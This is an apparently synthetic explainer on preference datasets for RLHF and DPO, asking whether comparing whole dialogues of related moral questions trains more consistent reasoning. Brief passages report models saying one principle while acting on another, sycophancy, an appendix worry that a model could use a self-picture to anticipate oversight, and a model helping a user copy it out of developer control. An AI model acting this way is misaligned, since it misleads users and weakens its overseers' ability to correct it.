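# Preference Datasets Built from Whole Dialogues, and Whether Coordinated Answers Improve Reasoning

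## What is a preference dataset, and what changes when it compares whole dialogues?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between outputs of a language model. Each record contains a prompt, two outputs and a mark on the one that a judge, either a person or another language model, thought better. The two outputs and their mark are called a preference pair. Developers use these pairs late in training, when a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to move it toward the answers people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

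In most preference data, a judge evaluates one answer at a time. A judge could instead compare whole dialogues, in which a user asks several related questions, and mark the better one. Training could then reward answers that fit together, which a judge cannot assess from a single answer. The hypothesis is that such training would also make a model reason better about principles and about cases it has not seen before.

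Comparisons are popular because judging is easier than writing. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that both people and models are far better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at producing a good one. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against, as with two poems on the same theme. Many moral questions also lack a right answer to check against.

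### How a preference pair trains a model

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives an example of a record whose prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer is Rayleigh scattering, with the explanation that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, which marks it only as the better of the two. Both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the difference.

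To learn from such marks, a training method needs a link between choices and numbers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output a score *r*. The probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

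If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the judge should prefer A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference enters the formula. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". People's preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question, and a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. If judges also care whether answers agree with one another, the same score has to reflect that too.

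The older of two common training routes begins with a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give an output a score. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces one number. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

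With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the judge really did prefer A, and about 1.31 if the judge preferred B. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the judges' choices reasonably well. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role has the name "policy" and the symbol π, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to maximise

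$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

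Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn this equation around and it gives the reward in terms of the policy,

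$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for a single pair of answers:

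$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, and ρ<sub>w</sub> and ρ<sub>l</sub> are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

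This loss can fall even when training makes the model less likely to give the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely, the ratio between the two changes is 8, and the loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.59. If the preferred answer instead becomes half as likely and the rejected one a sixteenth as likely, the ratio is still 8 and the loss is the same. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes this as a subtle risk of the method. Recent open models, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, still use DPO or a mixture that includes it, though Lambert regards it as a way to get a good model but not the best one.

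### Three questions about scarce resources

A single example will serve for everything that follows. A user asks a model three questions:

1. Should a hospital give its last ventilator to the patient likelier to survive, or draw lots?
2. Should a charity fund whatever saves most lives, or fund each disease equally?
3. What principle should govern scarce resources?

Each question has two defensible answers. For the third question, they could be "save as many lives as possible" and "treat competing claims equally". In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) make the same point about choosing which of two patients receives a kidney, where there is often no objectively correct choice. In their data, about 17 per cent of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the eight language models they tested. People disagree about these cases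 more than the models' answers suggest. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the structure of a model's moral decisions before asking whether they match human ones.

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations. In only two of these do all three answers follow one simple principle. In one, the model gives the ventilator to the likelier survivor, directs charity money to save the most lives, and states the principle "save as many lives as possible". In the other, it draws lots for the ventilator, divides the charity money equally, and states "treat competing claims equally". In two more combinations, the model decides both cases by one principle and then states the opposite one. In the remaining four, it decides the two cases by different principles, so whichever principle it states contradicts one of its decisions.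 Every answer is defensible by itself, so scoring the answers separately and adding the scores gives no obvious way to identify the two consistent combinations.

Coordinated answers are answers to related questions that could all follow from one set of beliefs or principles. Answers can meet this definition even if the model did not derive them from a principle. *Right vs. Right* (2024), a paper on ethical dilemmas, defines moral consistency more ambitiously, as an ability to keep to coherent principles across different situations.

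The count of two also depends on the principles being simple. Someone might draw lots for the ventilator because it can't be divided between two particular patients. The same person might want the charity to save as many lives as it can, because its money can be divided and the people it will help are not yet known. If the third answer states that distinction, all three answers are coordinated. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) works through a formal example with two policies for rationing ventilators: an efficient one, which first treats the patients who gain most, and a fair one, which first treats the worst-off. A single criterion favours the efficient policy when the share of vulnerable patients is above a threshold and the fair policy when it is below. A planner who switched between them during an epidemic might look inconsistent while following one rule throughout.

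Experiments on models show the same difficulty. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 19 model configurations scenarios in which two patients need one treatment and one of them has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The models held that patient responsible for the habit about as strongly as people did (4.43 on a five-point scale, against 4.42). Most people then gave the treatment to the less culpable patient, while the models mostly chose at random and called it unfair to let the behaviour decide. The models' answers fit a reasonable principle, that people are responsible for their habits but habits should not decide who gets treated. A judge who expects blame to have consequences would still mark them as a contradiction. If anything, the gap between blame and treatment choice grew when the models reasoned longer, which Hosseini and colleagues interpret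 as a sign of a stable commitment. So a judge of coordinated answers has to look at the reasons as well as whether the verdicts match.

### Four units of judgement

A model can learn different things from a preference pair depending on how much the judge compares at once. The table gives an invented record for each of four possibilities.

| Unit of judgement | What the two sides share | Marked better | Marked worse |
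|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated question | The ventilator question | "Draw lots, since each patient has an equal claim to a chance of living" | "Draw lots, since that is quick" |
| Final-turn comparison | All three questions, and the answers "draw lots" and "fund each disease equally" | "Treat competing claims equally" | "Save as many lives as possible" |
| Whole-dialogue comparison | The three questions, in one conversation | Lots; equal funding; "treat competing claims equally" | Lots; most lives; "treat competing claims equally" |
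| Set of answers from separate conversations | The three questions, each in a new conversation | Likelier survivor; most lives; "save as many lives as possible" | Likelier survivor; equal funding; "save as many lives as possible" |

A per-item label is a judgement of one answer to one question, made without regard to answers to other questions. It can reflect the answer's accuracy, clarity, tone and reasoning, but not whether the answer conflicts with something the model says elsewhere. For example, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked Claude 4.7 several times whether HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, makes a site safe. Two of the replies scored 9 or above for quality, but one stated that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, while the other stated that it guarantees only encryption.

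A final-turn comparison is a preference pair whose two dialogues are identical up to the last answer. According to Lambert, developers normally collect this kind of comparison when a conversation has several turns. An early example is *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on the dialogue agent Sparrow, in which raters compared alternative continuations of the same history. A final-turn comparison can show whether the last answer fits what came before, but the judge cannot reward better earlier answers because both sides share them. Suppose the history already contains the answers "draw lots" and "fund whatever saves most lives". A last answer that simply follows one principle contradicts the other, so the judge can at best prefer an answer that admits the conflict or explains it. Some developers collect a preference at every turn, but the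 conversation then usually continues from the chosen answer, so the two sides of each comparison still have the same history.

In a whole-dialogue comparison, the judge compares two dialogues as wholes, and they may differ in every answer. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) train on this kind of feedback in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, arguing that the value of some answers appears only later. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly. If it lacks the information to answer well, asking the user for details may be better, but a rater cannot tell until the user has replied and the chatbot has used the reply. A seller's high opening price may likewise look like a mistake at the time but turn out to be part of a sensible strategy. The ventilator answer is similar in that whether it fits depends on later answers.

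Comparing whole dialogues gives a vaguer signal, because a single mark covers the whole dialogue and doesn't show which answer made the difference. In the table's record, a reader can tell that the charity answer decided the judgement because it is the only one that differs. If all three answers differed, and one dialogue was also friendlier or longer, the mark alone would not show the judge's reason. One possible remedy is to collect judgements on both single turns and whole dialogues. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, includes human preferences of both kinds.

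The fourth unit is a set of answers from separate conversations, with no shared history. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, use such sets to measure consistency, but not to train for it. They give a model three variants of a scenario under one moral theory, such as utilitarianism, translate the three responses into formal logic, and check each pair for contradictions. One of their themes is fairness against efficiency when resources are limited, which is close to the ventilator case. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. The three models were small by current standards (the largest has 20 billion parameters), so the high figure may not hold for the best models of 2026. Researchers can use such sets to test whether a model takes the same position again when it has no record of having taken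 it, but not to see how it handles a change of mind, because no answer in the set can refer to another.

### Consistency and reasoning

Within-dialogue consistency is agreement among answers given in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. Cross-conversation consistency is agreement among answers given in separate conversations, where it cannot. Within-dialogue consistency is easier to achieve, at least in principle. The model receives the whole conversation so far as one sequence of text before it writes the next answer, so it can agree with its earlier answers by continuing the pattern. It might favour drawing lots and equal funding throughout Monday's conversation, then the likelier survivor and saving the most lives throughout Tuesday's, which would make it consistent within each conversation but not across the two.

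Conversation history can also change answers that the model would otherwise get right. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8 per cent of a set of questions about chakras correctly with no prior conversation, and none correctly after a conversation about chakras. The same conversation lowered its accuracy on general factual questions only from 99 to 95 per cent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) likewise found that Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation around them, and that these changes were more common when the conversation kept to one topic.

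A model that can see its earlier answer does not always stick to it. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models their own first response as context for a second decision, and the rate at which they reversed the decision ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. Models apparently differ in how far they treat an earlier answer as settled. Hosseini and colleagues, however, got qualitatively the same results whether they asked their questions in one running conversation or in isolation. The gap between consistency within a conversation and consistency across separate ones seems to vary with the model and the subject, so a result about one should not be treated as a result about the other.

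Higher-level reasoning means stating, applying and revising principles that bear on many questions. In the example, the first two questions require the model to apply a principle, and the third requires it to state one. If the user points out that the ventilator and charity answers conflict, the model has to revise one of them or find a better principle. A model can have one of these abilities without another. Nokhiz and colleagues observe that a model that can state a moral principle may still violate it when someone rephrases the scenario. Coordinated answers are therefore some evidence of higher-level reasoning, but a model could also produce them by repeating a slogan.

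One way to tell the difference is to test generalisation, or how well the model answers questions unlike those in its training data. For example, a model trained only on questions about ventilators and charities could be asked how to ration water in a drought. Another complication is sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. If the user mentions disliking lotteries before the first question, a sycophantic model may recommend treating the patient more likely to survive, then saving the most lives, then the principle that matches those choices. The three answers are fully consistent, so a judge who looked only at consistency would mark them as good.

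## What could comparing sets of answers teach that scoring each answer cannot?

The first two questions of the example have four pairs of answers. If we set subtler principles aside for now, two pairs are coordinated (choosing the likelier survivor and saving the most lives, or drawing lots and funding equally), and the other two mix the principles.

Suppose a judge scores the answers separately, with *s* for the ventilator answer and *t* for the charity answer, and adds the two scores. The coordinated pairs then get

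$$s(\text{survivor}) + t(\text{most lives}) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\text{lots}) + t(\text{equal}),$$

while the mixed pairs get

$$s(\text{survivor}) + t(\text{equal}) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\text{lots}) + t(\text{most lives}).$$

The two coordinated pairs contain the same four scores as the two mixed pairs, so both sets have the same total. This means the coordinated pairs can't both score higher than both mixed pairs. If one does, the other must score lower than both. For example, if choosing the likelier survivor scores 3, drawing lots 1, saving the most lives 2 and equal funding 1, the coordinated pairs score 5 and 2, and the mixed pairs score 4 and 3.

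Scoring each answer separately can still produce a consistent model. If every judge favours saving the most lives, answers that do so score highest on both questions, and a model trained on the scores will follow that principle. But separate scores cannot convey that either principle is acceptable as long as the model keeps to one.

Better judges don't remove the problem if the reward model still adds separate scores. Judges might compare whole pairs of answers and always prefer a coordinated pair to a mixed one with the same ventilator answer. When that answer is "likelier survivor", their choices raise the score for "most lives" relative to "equal funding". When it is "draw lots", their choices have the opposite effect. If the two cases are equally common, the best fit gives both charity answers the same score, and the loss stays at 0.69, the same as predicting a 50 per cent chance for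 every comparison. If four-fifths of the comparisons use "likelier survivor", the best fit predicts that "most lives" wins 80 per cent of the time, whatever the ventilator answer was. The reward model would then score "most lives" higher even though the judges cared only whether the answers matched.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved a more general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. They studied rewards that depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. In one example, an agent passes through two situations with the same two possible actions in each, and it behaves acceptably if it takes a different action in each. Any reward that makes both acceptable behaviours optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction,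 where any direction will do. They also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no such reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable behaviours were less alike.

The difficulty grows with the number of questions. A model that answers *n* two-way questions independently, choosing evenly each time, follows one of the two simple principles throughout with probability

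$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

A model that chose evenly at random would give coordinated answers 50 per cent of the time for two questions, 25 per cent for three and about 0.2 per cent for ten. Real models seldom choose evenly. Those that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney allocation mostly had a firm favourite. Firm habits make coordinated answers more likely if they happen to follow the same principle. A model that chooses the patient more likely to survive 95 per cent of the time, and "most lives" on the charity question 95 per cent of the time, gives a coordinated pair in about 90 per cent of cases. If it instead chooses "equal funding" 95 per cent of the time on the charity question, the figure is under 10 per cent, much worse than chance. Training that scores each answer separately cannot favour the first model over the second unless it also favours a principle.

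### Scoring the second answer in light of the first

The argument so far assumes that the charity answer's score doesn't depend on the ventilator answer. Without that assumption, the problem disappears. If *t(b|a)*, the score of charity answer *b* given ventilator answer *a*, is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't, both coordinated pairs score higher than both mixed pairs. Any score for the whole pair can be written in this form by setting *s* to zero and *t(b|a)* to the pair's score.

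This is a serious objection to the case for whole-dialogue comparisons. A reward model for chat normally receives the conversation so far along with the new answer, so it can learn such a score from final-turn comparisons. If one history contains "draw lots", another contains "likelier survivor", and judges mark the matching charity answer as better in each, the reward model can learn that answers should match. Ordinary multi-turn preference data can therefore teach some coordination, provided that judges read the earlier turns and take them into account.

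Abel and colleagues mention history-dependent rewards as the alternative to the ones they studied, but doubt that they are a reasonable target for learning because the number of possible histories grows so fast. With ten two-way questions, there are 512 possible histories before the last question. But a neural network doesn't need to be trained on all of them if it learns the general idea of matching, so this growth seems more likely to make learning harder than to prevent it.

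However, final-turn comparisons show only which continuation of a given history is better, not whether the history itself was good. Both sides share that history, so anything that depends on it alone cancels, as the factor Z(x) does in DPO.

In an invented case, a judge thinks it is reasonable to draw lots for a ventilator, and also thinks a charity should save as many lives as it can. In the table, two versions of the ventilator answer recommend lots for different reasons.

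| Ventilator answer | Charity answer | Judge's score for the dialogue | Another scoring that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lots, because one ventilator can't be divided" | Most lives | 9 | 2 |
| "Lots, because one ventilator can't be divided" | Equal funding | 7 | 0 |
| "Lots, because numbers should never count" | Most lives | 3 | 0 |
| "Lots, because numbers should never count" | Equal funding | 6 | 3 |

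When the history contains the first reason, the judge prefers "most lives" by 2 points. When it contains the second, "most lives" would contradict it, and the judge prefers "equal funding" by 3. The scoring in the last column has the same two margins, so final-turn comparisons cannot rule it out, however many are collected. But it ranks the last dialogue highest, while the judge ranks the first highest. Whole-dialogue comparisons between those two would show which scoring matches the judge's.

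"Numbers should never count" is a clear and confident reason, so a judge who saw only the ventilator question might well prefer it. The problem appears one question later, when the model must either contradict itself or give a worse answer about the charity. Comparing whole dialogues can count this against the early answer. Lang and colleagues made a similar argument about conversations in which a clarifying question proves useful later. A judge scoring one answer at a time could mark down the sweeping reason immediately, but would have to guess which questions were coming.

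Whole-dialogue comparisons have only a small advantage over final-turn comparisons when no early answer causes trouble later. If two principles are equally good on every question, a model can pick its first answer at random and stay consistent with it. Comparing whole dialogues is worth the extra effort when a principle looks fine in one case and bad in the next. Philosophers deal with such cases by looking for a "reflective equilibrium", adjusting their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to the problem of generalising beyond training data, because intuitions cover a limited range of familiar cases and it becomes less clear how a concept applies as the cases become stranger.

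### When the model cannot see its other answers

A conditional score helps only if the model can see the answer it is supposed to match. In separate conversations it can't.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, propose a general framework for this situation. They start from the observation that standard objectives add up a quantity for each input separately, whether that quantity is the probability of a reference answer or a reward. To this they add a consistency function φ, which takes a whole set of inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* and answers *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* and returns a higher value when the answers fit together better. The aim is to make

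$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

large, where *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the model. A simple φ returns 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. If the three scarcity questions go to a model that chooses evenly and independently, and only the two simple principles count as consistent, the expected value is −0.75.

Consistency alone is a poor goal, so each of their objectives combines φ with an ordinary training objective, which they write as L(θ). The strictest version is a hard constraint: maximise L(θ) using only models that satisfy φ. Gradient-based training can't easily enforce this, and developers would usually approximate it when the model is in use, by discarding sets of answers that conflict. A soft constraint instead maximises

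$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where λ sets how much consistency is worth compared with everything else. Reinforcement learning can optimise this by treating φ as a reward. The last version, posterior regularisation, considers the collection Q of all distributions over sets of answers that satisfy the constraint, finds the member closest to the current model, and moves the model toward it:

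$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but according to its explanation, training should shrink the distance.) Researchers usually approximate this by fine-tuning the model on sampled sets of answers that pass the consistency check.

Suppose a model chooses the likelier survivor 90 per cent of the time and "most lives" 30 per cent of the time, in separate conversations. It gives both life-saving answers in 27 per cent of pairs and both egalitarian answers in 7 per cent, so 34 per cent of its pairs are coordinated. The filter keeps only those pairs, so life-saving answers make up 27/34, or about 79 per cent, of the training data for each question. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the proportions in its filtered data exactly, the share of coordinated pairs rises to 67 per cent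 after one round, 88 after two and 99 after three.

The model's rate of choosing "most lives" on the charity question has risen from 30 per cent to nearly 100, although no judge marked that answer as better. Scoring each answer separately could have produced this change only by favouring the answer itself. Here, the charity answer shifted towards "most lives" because the model's habit on the ventilator question was firmer. Had the model originally chosen "most lives" only 5 per cent of the time on the charity question, its habit there would have been the firmer one, and the same filter would have pushed both answers toward equality. The filter reinforces the firmer habit, which may not be the better one.

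Pres and colleagues divide consistency functions into two classes. The first, instance-level constraints, connects answers that don't refer to one another. Some of these constraints require an answer to stay the same. For sycophancy, the inputs could be the same question from users who reveal different opinions, and φ penalises the model if its answer follows the user's opinion. Others require answers to change together. For example, a model that learns a new fact should start to reject statements that contradict it. The ventilator and charity questions also fit the instance-level class.

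Meta-level constraints connect a model's behaviour with what it says about that behaviour. The third scarcity question would belong to this class if it read "What principle do you follow when resources are scarce?" When the stated principle and the decisions disagree, training can change the statement to fit the behaviour, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or change the behaviour to fit the statement, which they call self-alignment. In one of their examples, a model predicts the positions of planets well, and they would like it to state the rule behind its predictions too. φ could check this rule by applying it to the same data. The rule would have to be simpler than the predictor, since otherwise it would only repeat what the predictor does.

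### Is consistency easier to specify?

One objection to the framework is that the hard part remains in defining φ, because someone still has to decide which questions are related and which answers agree. Pres and colleagues reply that checking two answers for consistency is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. *Bias augmented consistency training reduces biased reasoning*, a post introducing an earlier training method, likewise suggests that checking consistency may be easier than checking a model's reasoning or its final predictions. That claim is plausible for a question and its paraphrase, but less so for questions about scarce resources, where the judge has to make a moral judgment about whether a reason such as "one ventilator can't be divided" removes the apparent conflict.

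A model can also satisfy φ with useless answers, such as replying "It depends on the circumstances" to all three questions. Pres and colleagues would therefore train for consistency together with helpfulness, or train for consistency afterwards with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Too much weight on consistency can still favor vague answers. For example, if committed answers are worth 1 for helpfulness and agree a quarter of the time, while vague answers are worth 0.2 and never conflict, the vague answers score higher under the soft constraint once λ exceeds about 1.07.

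The paper concedes that consistency may reduce performance where flexibility is useful, and says that when this happens is an open empirical question. In high-stakes uses, it would accept some loss of accuracy to get a model whose behaviour people can audit. It also addresses the worry that scale has often made hand-built structure obsolete, answering that its own structure applies to the model's outputs and does not change the architecture. The appendix discusses safety objections, including the danger that a model trained for consistency could develop a stable picture of itself and use it to anticipate oversight. It replies that a model trained to describe itself faithfully would be easier to oversee, though this depends on the training having worked.

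Pres and colleagues end the paper by suggesting that consistency training "may" carry over to relations and questions outside the training data, much as instruction tuning on a limited set of formats gave models a general ability to follow instructions. This is the paper's most important claim for the hypothesis, but it is a conjecture that none of the reported experiments test. The filter example also shows how a model could become fully consistent on two questions just by learning a fixed habit on each.

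### Earlier proposals

In a discussion of evaluation, Pres and colleagues also mention that developers could train a reward model on human judgements of consistency, as they now do for general quality. Those judgements would be close to a preference dataset of coordinated answers. Related ideas had appeared earlier in several informal proposals on internet forums.

ryan_greenblatt (2021) made an early proposal in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, a post on LessWrong. A model would answer questions, a second copy would judge whether the answers were truthful, and training would raise the share judged truthful. Another model might be trained to generate questions on which the others disagreed. ryan_greenblatt expressed little confidence in the result. The answers might improve only in style, or only on the questions used in training.

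*Automating Consistency*, which a forum user wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had become notorious for defending its own errors, comes nearer to judging a dialogue. It describes four steps:

1. Ask the model for a claim and for statements that support it.
2. Remove the conversation and ask the model whether each supporting statement is true.
3. Ask separately whether the statement, if true, would support the claim.
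4. If either check fails, subtract a large penalty from the score of the original output, then apply the same procedure to the supporting statements.

Here an early answer loses points because of what the model says later, which can't happen when each answer is labeled separately. Repeating a question without the earlier conversation also tests whether the model is consistent across conversations. In the ventilator case, a model that supported drawing lots by saying "numbers should never count" would have to endorse that sentence in a new conversation, where it had no earlier decision to justify. But the procedure checks only whether the model's answers are consistent, so a false statement that the model consistently endorses would pass.

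*LLM coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*, another LessWrong post, suggests fine-tuning a model against measures of its own coherence to counterbalance other reinforcement learning. One commenter asked whether the post meant coherence within a conversation or across conversations, which need very different methods, and wondered whether training would change anything deeper than surface answers. None of these proposals has judges compare two whole dialogues of related questions. It is unclear who first suggested that. *Automating Consistency* comes closest, though its author doubted that even its own idea was new.

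### Identical preferences, different principles

A set of answers might teach more than coordination. A developer may also want the model to learn a particular principle, but an individual preference often fits several. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using preferences about cheese.

Li and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, add a training stage called midtraining between a model's initial training on text and its fine-tuning. In this stage, the model reads synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which describes how it should behave and why. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One cited affordability and the other a liking for American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same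 cheese conversations. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

The cheese data helped models generalise, since those that had read a spec but had no cheese training generalised less well to its value. But the cheese data didn't determine which value the models would learn. The data consisted of examples to imitate, not preference pairs, but a pair that ranks cream cheese above Brie could be explained in the same ways. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives an example from preference annotation. From the labels alone, one might infer that an annotator preferred a reply because it was more detailed, but the annotator's written reasons were that the other reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

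Later experiments complicate the lesson. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional shipping world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews, either by following an egalitarian charter or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives gave the same answer. When the motives later called for different answers, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time, much as in the cheese example. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13 per cent for the charter model and 46 per cent for the profit model.

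A few examples in which two principles disagree can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents about one of them. This supports the view that ambiguous preferences don't determine the principle, but it also suggests a simple remedy that doesn't require comparing sets, which is to label individual questions on which the candidate principles disagree. Comparing whole dialogues has no advantage if all their questions are as ambiguous as the cheese questions. A model that prefers cream cheese to Brie in ten consecutive answers is consistent with both specs. The dialogue has to include a question on which the principles disagree, or one that asks for the principle directly.

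Asking models directly is not enough, because their statements can contradict their decisions. The charter model that had begun to prioritize profit still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned through the charter's concepts, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A judge who saw only the model's statements, or only ambiguous decisions, would miss this conflict, but seeing a statement beside a decision that tests it would reveal it. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and relied mainly on this one invented world, so the exact percentages could differ in other settings.

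### Aren't correct answers consistent anyway?

True statements can't contradict one another, so a model that answers every question correctly is consistent without being trained for it. A developer who can check each answer might as well score the answers individually. Rewarding agreement would at best add no information to those scores, and at worst reward answers that are wrong in the same way.

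For many factual and mathematical questions, scoring each answer separately is enough, or nearly so. A model that answers each of ten related questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 60 per cent of the time, but raising its accuracy will also remove the contradictions. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from training on separate answers if the model is capable enough and the data cover enough cases. They doubt that the data do, because sycophancy and factual contradictions persist even though developers have already used much of the available text.

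The argument only works when there is an answer key, and many questions don't have one. Emery Cooper, who works on tests of conceptual reasoning, notes that much of the work people hope AI will do on managing AI risks can't practically be checked against experience and depends on the kind of argument philosophers use. No measurement will show whether drawing lots was the right way to allocate the ventilator. The judge can at least check whether answers to such questions are consistent with each other, though consistent answers may still be wrong.

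Training a model against an answer key that covers only some questions may not teach it to answer related ones. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning, and the models learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two clauses, which the models had met only in midtraining documents, the larger model followed the charter 53 per cent of the time and a smaller one 37 per cent.

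*Broadening the training set for alignment*, another forum proposal, recommends training on more types of decision and in more varied contexts. One such decision is whether a model should help a persuasive user copy it out of its developer's control. The proposal compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, but it may not recognise a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below. Commenters replied that Anthropic had apparently tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more aware of being tested. They also objected that the space of possible conversations is so large that even a much broader training set would cover little of it.

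Broader coverage and comparison of sets could work together. If a developer has a trusted answer to the ventilator question but not the charity question, a judge can look for the charity answer that fits the trusted one. This extends the answer key to a question it didn't cover, but an error in the key would spread in the same way.

Broader coverage doesn't help when a question has several defensible answers, as each of the scarcity questions does. Developers could label every answer by one principle, and separate scores would then be enough, but they would be settling for all users a question on which people disagree. Pres and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the model follows the principles each user has stated. Users who share a principle should get answers that agree, and the model shouldn't impose one user's principle on another user who holds a conflicting one. This again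 means accepting either principle, provided the model keeps to the one it follows. Scoring each answer in context is enough to teach this if the user's principles are visible in the conversation, but the judge has to look at the whole set of answers if the model has only its own earlier answers to go by.

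## How are dialogue preference datasets built, and what do they compare?

Most published multi-turn preference data compares only final turns. Some collections record votes on whole conversations, and a method called MUSIC builds whole-dialogue pairs automatically. None of these were designed specifically to teach coordinated answers, though parts of them could be used for that.

### Choosing between answers, turn by turn

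Anthropic collected an early dialogue preference dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any topic they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from their choice. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons. Another 44,000 came from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful response each time.

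In the first comparison of such a conversation, the worker judges responses to an isolated question, and each later comparison is a final-turn comparison. Four of these comparisons don't amount to a judgement of the whole dialogue, because the worker finishes only one dialogue and the four rejected responses are never continued. If a worker picks "lots, because numbers should never count" on the ventilator question and that reason then causes trouble on the charity question, the earlier mark doesn't change.

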